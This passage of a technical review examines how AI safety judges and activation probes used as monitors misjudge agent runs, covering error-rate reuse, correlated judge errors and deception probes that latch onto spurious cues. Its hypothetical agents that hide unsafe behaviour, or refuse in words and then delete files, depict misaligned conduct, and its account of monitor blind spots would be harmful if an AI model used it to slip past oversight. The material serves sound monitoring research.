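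Similar evidence comes from the *Remembering More, Risking More* audit, where the safety judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, raised more false alarms when agents had access to stored memory. Memory raised the unsafe rate by 11 points according to the human labels and by 20 according to the judge's raw flags. Correcting the flags with error rates measured only on responses without memory would have given a rise of about 22 points, slightly worse than making no correction.

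### How large the bias is

Ameur and colleagues derive the error that remains in the reused correction however many runs and labels the evaluator collects. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the bias for an agent is:

[ θ × (sensitivity − sensitivity₀) + (1 − θ) × (specificity₀ − specificity) ] / J₀

Here θ, sensitivity and specificity are the true values for that agent's runs. The values marked with a zero come from the labelled subset. Fiedler derives the same formula.

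The first term counts the extra unsafe runs that the judge catches on this agent, and the second counts the extra safe runs that it wrongly flags. Both wrongly raise the corrected unsafe rate, and dividing by J₀ makes them larger. As with chance errors in the estimated rates, specificity matters far more than sensitivity when unsafe behaviour is rare.

Differences in a judge's error rates can reverse the ranking of two agents by measured rate of unsafe behaviour. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.97 on short runs and 0.91 on long ones, while its sensitivity is 0.85 on both. Two thirds of the safe runs in the labelled subset were short, so the evaluator measured an average specificity of 0.95. Agent A produces only long runs and agent B only short ones.

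| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Specificity on its runs | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Flag rate | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Corrected rate, assuming 0.95 | 6.9% | 1.6% |

Agent A is half as unsafe as agent B but appears more than four times as unsafe. The measured order reverses whenever the difference between the two biases is larger than the true difference between the agents and has the opposite sign. Here the biases are +4.9 and −2.4 points, a difference of 7.3 points, while the true difference is only 2 points.

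The reused correction cannot fix a wrong ranking. It applies the same linear formula to every agent, so the agent with the higher flag rate always gets the higher corrected rate. It also makes a wrong ranking look more convincing, because it widens the difference between A and B from 4.2 points to 5.3.

A much smaller change in specificity would make agent A look worse than agent B. If the judge's specificity were 0.95 on agent B, this would happen once its specificity on agent A fell below about 0.934.

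Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts does not reliably solve the problem. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting moves the judge's accuracy on each kind of run further from one half. If a judge makes random errors and is right 60% of the time on short runs and 40% on long ones, a majority of three independent verdicts would be right 65% and 35% of the time. The gap would grow from 20 points to 30.

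### Testing the reused correction

Ameur and colleagues built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents whose runs differed in how hard they were to judge. They repeated the evaluation 250 times and compared the reused correction with random human audits of each agent's own runs. The audits used the weighting described in the previous section.

| Method | Largest bias for any agent | Average coverage of 95% intervals |
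|---|---|---|
| Reused correction | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Uniform random audit | under 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| Audit focused on uncertain runs | under 0.3 points | 95.0% |

The reused correction never put all four agents in the right order. The researchers had given it accurate error rates for the labelled set, so it failed because those rates did not fit the agents it was applied to. This shows that the method can fail completely. But the researchers chose how much the agents differed, so the 24.5 points does not indicate the size of the bias in a typical evaluation. They also say the method still needs tests on real agents and live judges.

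Evaluators could instead measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of run. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long responses, correcting the flag rate within each group and then averaging the results according to the new agent's own mix of short and long responses. This would give the right rate for both agents in the example above. In the four-agent benchmark, estimates that used separate error rates were as accurate as the audits when Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct error rates.

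Learning those error rates takes many labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 groups by length, task type and number of tool calls, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each group. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs fell into groups that met this requirement. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's runs gave an average error of about 2 points.

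This would be much harder if unsafe behaviour were rare. If 2% of runs were unsafe, the evaluator would have to label at least 12,000 randomly chosen runs to find five unsafe ones in each of 48 groups. The evaluator could use fewer groups, but each group might then again mix runs that are easy to judge with runs that are hard.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested reuse on real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which measures knowledge rather than safety. A judge read each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The reused correction estimated the judge's error rates from labelled Qwen answers and applied them to both models. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half from each model.

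On the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Reused correction | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

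Gemma was slightly better, but the reused correction placed it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern, with an estimate of −0.218 from the reused correction.

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The correction reused Qwen's acceptance rate for Gemma, so it counted as wrong many correct answers that the judge had rejected. It also divided by Qwen's J of 0.38, which more than doubled the error. With these error rates, the bias formula predicts that Gemma's estimated accuracy would be about 46 points too low. The estimate was 24.4% and the true accuracy was 76.6%, so the formula explains most of the 52-point error.

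Using each model's own labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful, because the formula divides by the judge's J, which was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate was three times the true difference and its interval excluded it. Fiedler treats this as a sign that even PPI++ can mislead when the judge is poor. An unlucky sample probably played a large part, because with a judge this weak, PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts on Gemma little weight and relies mainly on the labelled questions. Fiedler split the questions only once, so the similar PPI++ result with the second judge is not independent evidence.

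Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference between models, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. In biology, ΔJ with Mistral Large as the judge was −0.29, with an interval well away from zero, which was a clear warning against reusing the correction. In maths, the same judge's ΔJ interval included zero, but the reused correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler rightly says that a ΔJ interval containing zero is necessary for reuse but not sufficient.

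ΔJ can also miss differences in a judge's error rates, because J adds sensitivity and specificity, so a difference in one can offset a difference in the other. In engineering, Mistral Large recognised 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's, a difference well beyond chance. It was slightly better at recognising Gemma's correct answers, which partly offset this difference, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The reused correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true difference was 1.2.

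ΔJ can miss changes in a judge's error rates, and this is a bigger problem when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose the example judge's sensitivity rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on a new agent and its specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.90. J would stay at 0.80, so ΔJ would be zero, but correcting with the old error rates would turn a true unsafe rate of 2% into an estimate of about 8%. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

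### Bounds for an agent without labels

Sometimes an evaluator has no human labels for the new agent and cannot collect them. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range when the labelled subset does not cover some kinds of run. The range goes from the unsafe rate if none of the uncovered runs were unsafe to the rate if all of them were.

Suppose a fifth of a new agent's runs use a tool that no labelled run used, and the corrected unsafe rate on the other runs is 2%. Those other runs contribute 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Without further assumptions, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. If the evaluator could justify a limit of 5% on the unsafe rate for runs that use the new tool, the range would shrink to 1.6% to 2.6%, but nearly all of that precision would come from the assumption.

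An evaluator can also calculate how the estimate changes with the judge's assumed error rates. For a flag rate of 6.6%, a sensitivity between 0.80 and 0.90 and a specificity between 0.94 and 0.96 give an unsafe rate between 0.7% and 3.4%. Most of that range comes from varying specificity by one percentage point on either side of 0.95. The range excludes sampling error, which would widen it. If the ranges for two agents overlap, the evaluator should not rank one above the other.

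### Estimates from three judges

In theory, the unsafe rate can be estimated from three judges' verdicts without any human labels, provided that each judge has a positive J and their errors are independent given whether a run is truly unsafe. Two such judges would flag the same run more often than chance only because both respond to real unsafe behaviour, so their pattern of agreement gives information about how common that behaviour is.

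Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of those patterns add up to 1, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the unsafe rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. With two judges, there are only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

Ameur and colleagues show how to solve for the unsafe rate. If the errors are independent, the covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2 is:

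c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

The other two pairs follow the same pattern. The third central moment, T, is the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own flag rates:

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

The evaluator can calculate the left side from the verdicts alone. Solving the equation gives two possible values, θ and 1 − θ, and the sign of T shows which is right. A positive T means unsafe runs are the minority.

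The method depends heavily on the judges' errors being independent, because it cannot distinguish a safe run that all three judges wrongly flag from an unsafe run that all three correctly flag. The table shows what would happen with three judges that each have the example judge's error rates. In the second and third rows, all three wrongly flag some of the same safe runs, and their other errors remain independent.

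| Safe runs that fool all three, as a share of all runs | Correlation between two judges' errors | Estimated unsafe rate (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 0.19 | 2.9% |
| 2% | 0.38 | 3.9% |

Real judges' errors are correlated by about this much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, and a higher one among accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, a significant difference appeared only when shared errors were ignored.

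*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found still higher correlations, of 0.33 to 0.39. Nine models from seven families judged language questions, such as whether one statement follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On one dataset, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

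One possible explanation is that some questions are harder for everyone. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and on that dataset difficulty explained at most 13.5% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Statistical methods for combining the votes closed at most 11% of the shortfall. One of them, Dawid–Skene, infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement and, like the three-judge method, assumes independence. The dataset may exaggerate the problem for safety evaluation, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, and the judges were wrong on about a third of them.

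Safety judges also share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues tested each of four judges on responses that the other three had all misclassified. Three of the judges were right on only 17% to 30% of these, compared with 51% to 59% of responses overall. On some harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The responses were unusually difficult, since an earlier judge had flagged them all, but evaluators often need a panel for such cases.

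Choosing judges with opposite tendencies does not guarantee that their errors are independent either. On the phone-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, GPT-5-mini was usually too strict and Qwen2.5-VL-72B too lenient. Of the 931 runs, 48 were misjudged by most methods using GPT-5-mini, and 78 by most methods using Qwen. If these errors were independent, about four runs would be in both groups, but 22 were.

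Ameur and colleagues suggest replacing the single estimate with a range that allows for a stated amount of dependence between the judges' errors. In one simulated example, the estimate that assumed independent errors was 50.2% and the true value was 52.5%. Allowing for the full dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The evaluator cannot use the same three judges to work out how much dependence to allow for. That requires outside evidence, such as human labels, but the method's main attraction was that it avoided them. Ameur and colleagues sensibly treat a panel of judges only as an additional check on a human audit.

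### When reuse is defensible

Properly checking the assumption that a judge has the same error rates on different agents can take more labels than avoiding the assumption. To estimate the difference in the example judge's specificity between two agents to within one percentage point, people would need to label about 3,650 safe runs from each. With that many labels, they could measure each agent's unsafe rate to within about half a point without the judge. Reusing the judge's error rates can save labels only if the evaluator applies them to many later agents, and the check does not prove that those agents will resemble the first two.

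Reusing a judge's error rates is easiest to justify across similar versions of one agent, tested on the same tasks with the same judge and prompt. The claimed difference should also be much larger than the likely bias. If specificity might vary by 3 points between versions, the difference between two low corrected rates could be wrong by almost 4 points. An error of that size could explain a rise from 2% to 4%, but not one from 2% to 30%.

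Even then, the evaluator should label a few of the new agent's flagged runs to check the reused error rates, which imply how many of those runs should be unsafe. For agent A in the earlier example, they imply that 56% of flagged runs are unsafe, when the true figure is 16%. In a random sample of 20 flagged runs, the evaluator would expect about 11 to be unsafe but would typically find about three, which would be enough to reject the reused correction.

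This check is good at finding extra false alarms but poor at finding extra misses. Suppose a new agent hides its unsafe behaviour better, so the example judge's sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.40 while its specificity stays at 0.95. If the true unsafe rate is 2%, the reused correction would give an estimate of 0.9%. Labelling flagged runs would reveal almost nothing about this error, because 14% of flags would be correct and the correction would lead us to expect 13%. To detect the problem, people would have to read a large random sample of the runs that the judge passed.

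## What mislabelled examples do to a probe

Training a probe on a judge's labels also trains it on the judge's mistakes. In the running example, 490 of the 660 runs labelled unsafe (74%) are actually safe, and 30 of the 9,340 runs labelled safe are unsafe. The damage depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern that the probe can learn from the activations than on how many labels are wrong.

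### From verdicts to training labels

Yoo and Skapars (2026) describe a typical procedure for training a probe in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. GPT-4o labelled a model's responses to role-playing scenarios as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. They ran the rest through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged the layer-15 activations over the tokens of each response, and fitted a logistic regression to predict GPT-4o's labels from these averages. The AgentDecept probes were trained in a similar way on whole agent runs.

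Dropping ambiguous responses from the training data probably removes many labelling errors. But it also means the probe is not trained on borderline cases, which it will have to score when used as a monitor.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) sampled five ChatGPT answers to each question in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and used a language model to mark every answer against the answer key. Marking errors should be rare with a key, but a safety judge seldom has anything equivalent.

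They kept only questions on which the five answers were all right or all wrong, so every answer to a question has the same label. A probe could therefore score well by recognising questions that the model finds hard, without assessing the answer.

### Errors that depend only on the true class

Suppose the example judge has a 15% chance of missing any unsafe run and a 5% chance of flagging any safe one, whatever the run looks like. Let h be a run's activations and η(h) the chance that a run with those activations is truly unsafe. The earlier formula for the flag rate applies to these runs alone, with η(h) in place of the overall unsafe rate:

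chance of a flag = J × η(h) + (1 − specificity)

A probe trained on the judge's labels estimates the left-hand side. For the example judge, that is 0.80 × η(h) + 0.05.

| True chance that the run is unsafe | What an ideal probe learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 85% |

The second column rises whenever the first does, so an ideal probe ranks the runs correctly even though three quarters of the positive labels it was trained on are wrong. Its AUROC against the true labels is as high as if every training label had been correct.

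The scores themselves are wrong, which matters to anyone who reads them as probabilities. Suppose a developer wants human reviewers to check every run that has at least a 5% chance of being unsafe. This probe gives every run a score of at least 5%, so a cut-off of 5% would send the reviewers all 10,000 runs. The correct cut-off would be 9%, the score this probe gives a run whose true chance of being unsafe is 5%.

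*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows that the usual cut-off of one half shifts to (sensitivity + 1 − specificity)/2, which is 0.45 here. Evaluators who set the cut-off by the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, as the AgentDecept study did, avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that when errors depend only on the true class, the probe with the highest AUROC on the noisy labels also has the highest AUROC on the correct ones. The same is true of balanced accuracy, and they give evidence that essentially no other common measure has this property. Plain accuracy lacks it, so an evaluator who chooses between probes by their percent agreement with the judge may pick one that is less accurate on the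 correct labels.

### What the errors cost with limited data

The simplest probe, which subtracts the average activations of the runs labelled safe from the average of those labelled unsafe, shows the cost most clearly. In the example, the "unsafe" average is 25.8% truly unsafe runs and 74.2% safe ones. The "safe" average contains 0.3% unsafe runs. The difference between the two averages is therefore:

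(precision − miss share) × (true unsafe average − true safe average)

The probe points in the right direction, but the difference that defines it is only 0.254 times as long as it would be with correct labels, so random variation in the activations obscures it more easily. Having 660 positive labels instead of 200 makes the "unsafe" average less noisy, but this only partly compensates for the shorter difference.

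If activations vary as much among safe runs as among unsafe ones, 10,000 judge-labelled runs estimate the direction about as accurately as 2,000 correctly labelled runs, of which about 41 would be unsafe. The ratio is ρ², the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels, which also limited the gain from PPI++. An evaluator could match the accuracy of 10,000 correctly labelled runs by having the judge label about 49,000, which may well be affordable.

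Forty-one unsafe examples may even be enough to train a probe for behaviour that is easy to recognise. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that very few positive examples can produce a useful probe if negatives are plentiful. However, the paper's test included spam detection. According to the paper, this is a relatively simple concept for modern models, and success on it does not guarantee success on complex misbehaviour.

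The general theory gives smaller penalties. Natarajan and colleagues' limits on the extra error grow in proportion to 1/J, which is only 1.25 for the example judge. These limits are worst-case guarantees for training methods that correct for label errors, so they do not predict how much data an ordinary probe needs. Menon and colleagues' limit for AUROC contains the factor 1/(precision − miss share), which is 3.9, but the larger number of positive labels offsets much of it.

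Many researchers train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If the evaluator kept all 660 flagged runs and a random 660 unflagged ones, the share of wrong labels would rise from 5.2% to 37%. The ideal probe would still rank runs correctly, but a developer who had seen only the judge's 94.8% agreement with humans might not expect so many wrong labels in the training set.

### What a linear probe can get wrong

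The ranking result assumes that the probe can represent the flag probability exactly, which a logistic regression probe usually can't do. Its output falls towards 0 for runs that look clearly safe, but the judge flags 5% of even the safest runs. Training can therefore only approximate the flag probability, and this can change the probe's direction as well as its scores.

If the activations of safe and unsafe runs form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread, label errors whose likelihood depends only on a run's true class do not change the direction that logistic regression finds with enough data. Real activations may not have this shape. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that a broad family of training methods, including those that minimise the logistic loss, is ill-suited even to purely random label errors.

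In that proof, the failure comes from a few mislabelled examples far from the boundary. Each adds a large loss when the classifier is confident, so training lowers the weight on the feature that separates the classes and may rely on a worse one for examples near the boundary. Because the proof uses a specially constructed dataset, it shows that a linear probe can fail this way, not that one usually will.

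### Errors that follow a cue

Judges' errors usually depend on more than the true class. In the *Remembering More, Risking More* audit, the judge's false-flag rate rose from 5% to 17% when the agent had access to memory. Errors may also depend on an alarming tone, the length of a run or a stock refusal phrase. All of these features are reflected in the activations, so a probe can learn them.

Suppose the unsafe behaviour in the running example is deleting files the user wanted to keep. Agents apologise in 5% of runs, equally often whether or not they deleted anything. The judge treats every apology as an admission and flags the run.

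| Run | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with an apology | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe, no apology | 190 | 160 |
| Safe, with an apology | 490 | 490 |
| Safe, no apology | 9,310 | 0 |

The judge still makes 170 correct flags and 490 false ones, so its sensitivity is still 0.85 and its specificity 0.95. An auditor who measured only those two figures could not distinguish this judge from one whose errors are random.

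Now give the probe two perfectly readable features, one for deletion and one for an apology. The difference-of-averages method sets each weight to the feature's frequency among flagged runs minus its frequency among unflagged ones:

- Deletion gets 170/660 − 30/9,340, or 0.25.
- Apology gets 500/660 − 0/9,340, or 0.76.

The probe gives an apology, the judge's cue, three times the weight of the unsafe behaviour. A safe run with an apology scores 0.76, and an unsafe run without one scores 0.25. The 500 highest-scoring runs are the 500 that contain an apology. Only 10 of them are unsafe, the same number a reviewer would expect in 500 runs chosen at random.

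If the same number of false flags had fallen on safe runs at random, the apology would get a weight of about zero, and with enough data the 200 unsafe runs would rank in the top 200. When the errors depend on whether a run contains an apology, even a million runs would only give more precise estimates of the same two weights. A more flexible probe would do no better, because the judge flags safe runs with an apology more often than unsafe runs without one.

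The probe's AUROC against the true labels would still be 0.95, because most safe runs contain no apology and score zero. But human reviewers would see only the highest-scoring runs, where the probe fails completely.

Some errors that vary between runs do little harm. If a judge is unreliable mainly on borderline runs, its chance of flagging a run may still rise steadily with the true chance that the run is unsafe, so that ranking runs by either chance gives the same order. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, that the effect of errors depends on how they are spread across the features.

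A judge that sees too little of a run is likely to make the harmful kind of error. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply could not distinguish these faulty runs from the clean originals, because its input was identical. It flagged both at exactly the same rates, from 34% to 76% depending on the type of fault, so the rates for the faulty runs alone would wrongly suggest partial detection.

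Those flags can depend only on the wording of the request and the reply, so a probe trained on them would learn that wording. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all the faults of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. An evaluator whose judge sees only the request and the reply would gain far more from showing it the whole run than from collecting more of its labels.

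Missed cases can also follow a pattern. Only 0.3% of the negative labels in the example are wrong, but if in all 30 missed runs the agent refused in words and then deleted the files anyway, the probe would have 30 negative examples of that behaviour and no positive ones. It might still recognise the deletion from what it learned on the other unsafe runs, but its training labels would not reward it for doing so.

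### The truth or what the labeller would say

Researchers on eliciting latent knowledge have studied this problem since a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. They want to extract what a model has learned about the world, including things that a human observer would get wrong. If they train a reporter, such as a probe, on questions that people can answer, at least two kinds of reporter will fit the training data well. One reports what the model has learned, and the other predicts what the human labeller would say. Their answers differ only where the labeller is mistaken.

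If a safety judge labelled the runs in the apology example, a probe that classified every run correctly would match the judge's label on 94.8% of runs. A probe that flagged every deletion and every apology would match on 99.7%. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the second probe, and a larger training set makes that result more certain.

A model may represent the truth clearly even when its output is unreliable, which is one reason for optimism. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises several earlier studies that found this. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested it by fine-tuning models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers still usually recovered the correct answer. The best method closed 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful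 and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

This is good evidence that the correct answer can remain readable when a model's output is wrong, but weaker evidence about a probe trained on a judge's mistakes. In Mallen and colleagues' main tests, the probes learned from correct labels in contexts where the model answered truthfully, so learning to predict a labeller's mistakes would not have helped them fit the training data.

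### Training on random and realistic errors

Several experiments vary the quality of training labels while keeping the test labels correct. The results for random errors fit the theory fairly well. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped the labels of some customer reviews before training three language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The table shows the models' accuracy.

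| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Performance fell slightly with 20% of labels flipped and, in most cases, steeply by 40%. The balanced training set in the running example has 37% wrong labels, which dilute the difference between the two groups as much as random flips at that rate would. The comparison is rough, because fine-tuning adjusts many more parameters than fitting a probe does. Llama-2 also did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so some of these figures probably vary by several points between training runs.

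*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help probes cope with mislabelled training examples. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A probe trained on these features might ignore random errors more easily. Across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, with up to half of the training labels randomly flipped, such probes did no better on average than ordinary logistic regression at any error rate.

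The most relevant result from Kantamneni and colleagues involved errors they had not planned, in CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They found that most of the sentences labelled grammatical but classified as ungrammatical by their probes were truly ungrammatical. They then used the majority verdict of three language models on 1,000 sentences as a cleaner reference, which differed from 25% of the original labels.

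Probes trained on the original labels were about as accurate against this reference as the labels themselves. On the disputed sentences, a classifier that used a single autoencoder feature did best, a probe with 128 features came next, and logistic regression on the full activations did considerably worse. One would expect this ranking if more flexible probes reproduce more of the labellers' mistakes.

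The evidence is only suggestive. On disputed sentences, a classifier is right only when it disagrees with the original label, so one that simply fits the labels less well has an advantage. The reference may also be wrong in places, since human speakers in an earlier check disputed only 13% of the labels.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge's errors with other kinds of error. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains answers that should rely on a supplied document, and people marked the ones that did not. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five sets of training labels to detect unsupported answers. They emphasise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

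| Training labels | Wrong labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | reference | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| AI judge | 25% | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting votes of selected annotators | 15% | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Randomly chosen dissenting votes | 15% | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 15% | 0.631 | 73.2% |

The judge's labels lowered F1 slightly less than the other noisy sets did, even though more of them were wrong. (The paper gives the judge's accuracy as 74.9%, though it says elsewhere that every noisy set has 15% errors.) The paper's introduction says that errors that depend on the example significantly hinder detection, unlike random errors. Its results section reports no significant difference between the two, and the table supports that finding.

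This should not reassure anyone who plans to train on judge labels, because the detector was poor even with human-verified labels and had little performance to lose. Asking a judge directly gave a higher F1 of 0.694. About 35% of the answers in the dataset were unsupported, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.52. Training on the judge's labels removed about a seventh of the detector's advantage over that baseline.

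Wenbo Chen and colleagues and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* both cite a 2022 text classification study by Zhu and colleagues, in which the language model BERT coped well with random label errors but much less well with realistic ones that depended on the text. Whether realistic errors are worse than random ones probably depends on how easily the model can learn what triggers them, which varies by task.

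### Weak supervisors and stronger models

Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that a strong pretrained model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than those labels, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. If it held for probes, a probe on a capable model's activations could outperform the judge that labelled its training data.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked when weak labels are worth buying. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on a mixture of correct labels and weak labels produced by a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents. The table shows the best average accuracy for each budget on balanced yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

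| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Weak labels were the best choice when the budget was small, and a mixture of weak and correct labels was best at intermediate budgets. Correct labels alone gave the highest accuracy, and more capable models needed fewer of them. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on a yes-or-no version of the MMLU knowledge test with only ten training examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. An evaluator training a probe on a frontier model's activations may therefore get more from a few dozen careful human labels than from thousands of AI judge verdicts, although these experiments fine-tuned whole models and did not test probes.

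Weak-to-strong results may also overstate how well a stronger model can avoid copying a safety judge's errors. When a small model answers science questions, many of its mistakes come from missing knowledge and may look almost random to a stronger model. If so, the stronger model can learn little from the small model's answers except the correct ones. But a judge that flags every apology makes predictable mistakes, which the stronger model can learn to reproduce perfectly.

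### Spurious cues in lie detectors

Probes can learn the wrong feature even when every label is correct. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, and the probe responded most strongly to punctuation.

Lie detectors have the same weakness, with more serious consequences. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained two probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one using statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other using simple role-playing scenarios. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate on unrelated chats. The researchers still considered this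 insufficient for a robust defence.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, put these and other published probes through harder tests. They had models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, and compared the characters' false answers with true answers from the same model as a normal assistant. Most of the probes separated the two well. But the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

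The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

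| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Wrong answer obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-playing scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired true and false replies (DolusChat) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

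The last column suggests that these probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. In most training data, honest answers also follow instructions, so the probes didn't have to separate the two. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on this test, and it ranked answers backwards on several other tests.

von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts and added questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. This broke the link between truth and obedience. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since they designed its training data to remove that very cue, but its 0.98 on the character test is better evidence that the approach works. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific cues almost perfectly and still scored only 0.17 when both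 answers followed the same character prompt.

The labels for these probes mostly came from how researchers constructed the examples, so judge errors cannot explain much of the failure, but they would make it harder to fix. Von Klinski and colleagues succeeded by adding examples in which the cue does not match the truth, and a judge that relies on the cue will mislabel exactly those examples. In the apology case, the judge would flag every safe run that contains an apology, so adding thousands of them would only strengthen the probe's mistaken weight on apologies.

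Yoo and Skapars' probe, trained on GPT-4o's labels, also transferred unevenly. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two tests about concealing insider trading and 0.61 on one about deliberately underperforming. Probes trained on each test's own data reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed and the original probe had learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars conclude that the original probe relied on surface features of the role-playing scenarios. They did not measure how many of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, so we can't tell how much those errors contributed.

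### The missing test on agent runs

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a judge's labels for agent runs and then tested it against human labels for runs of the same kind. AgentDecept comes close, but it tested its probes against labels from the same judge that labelled their training data.

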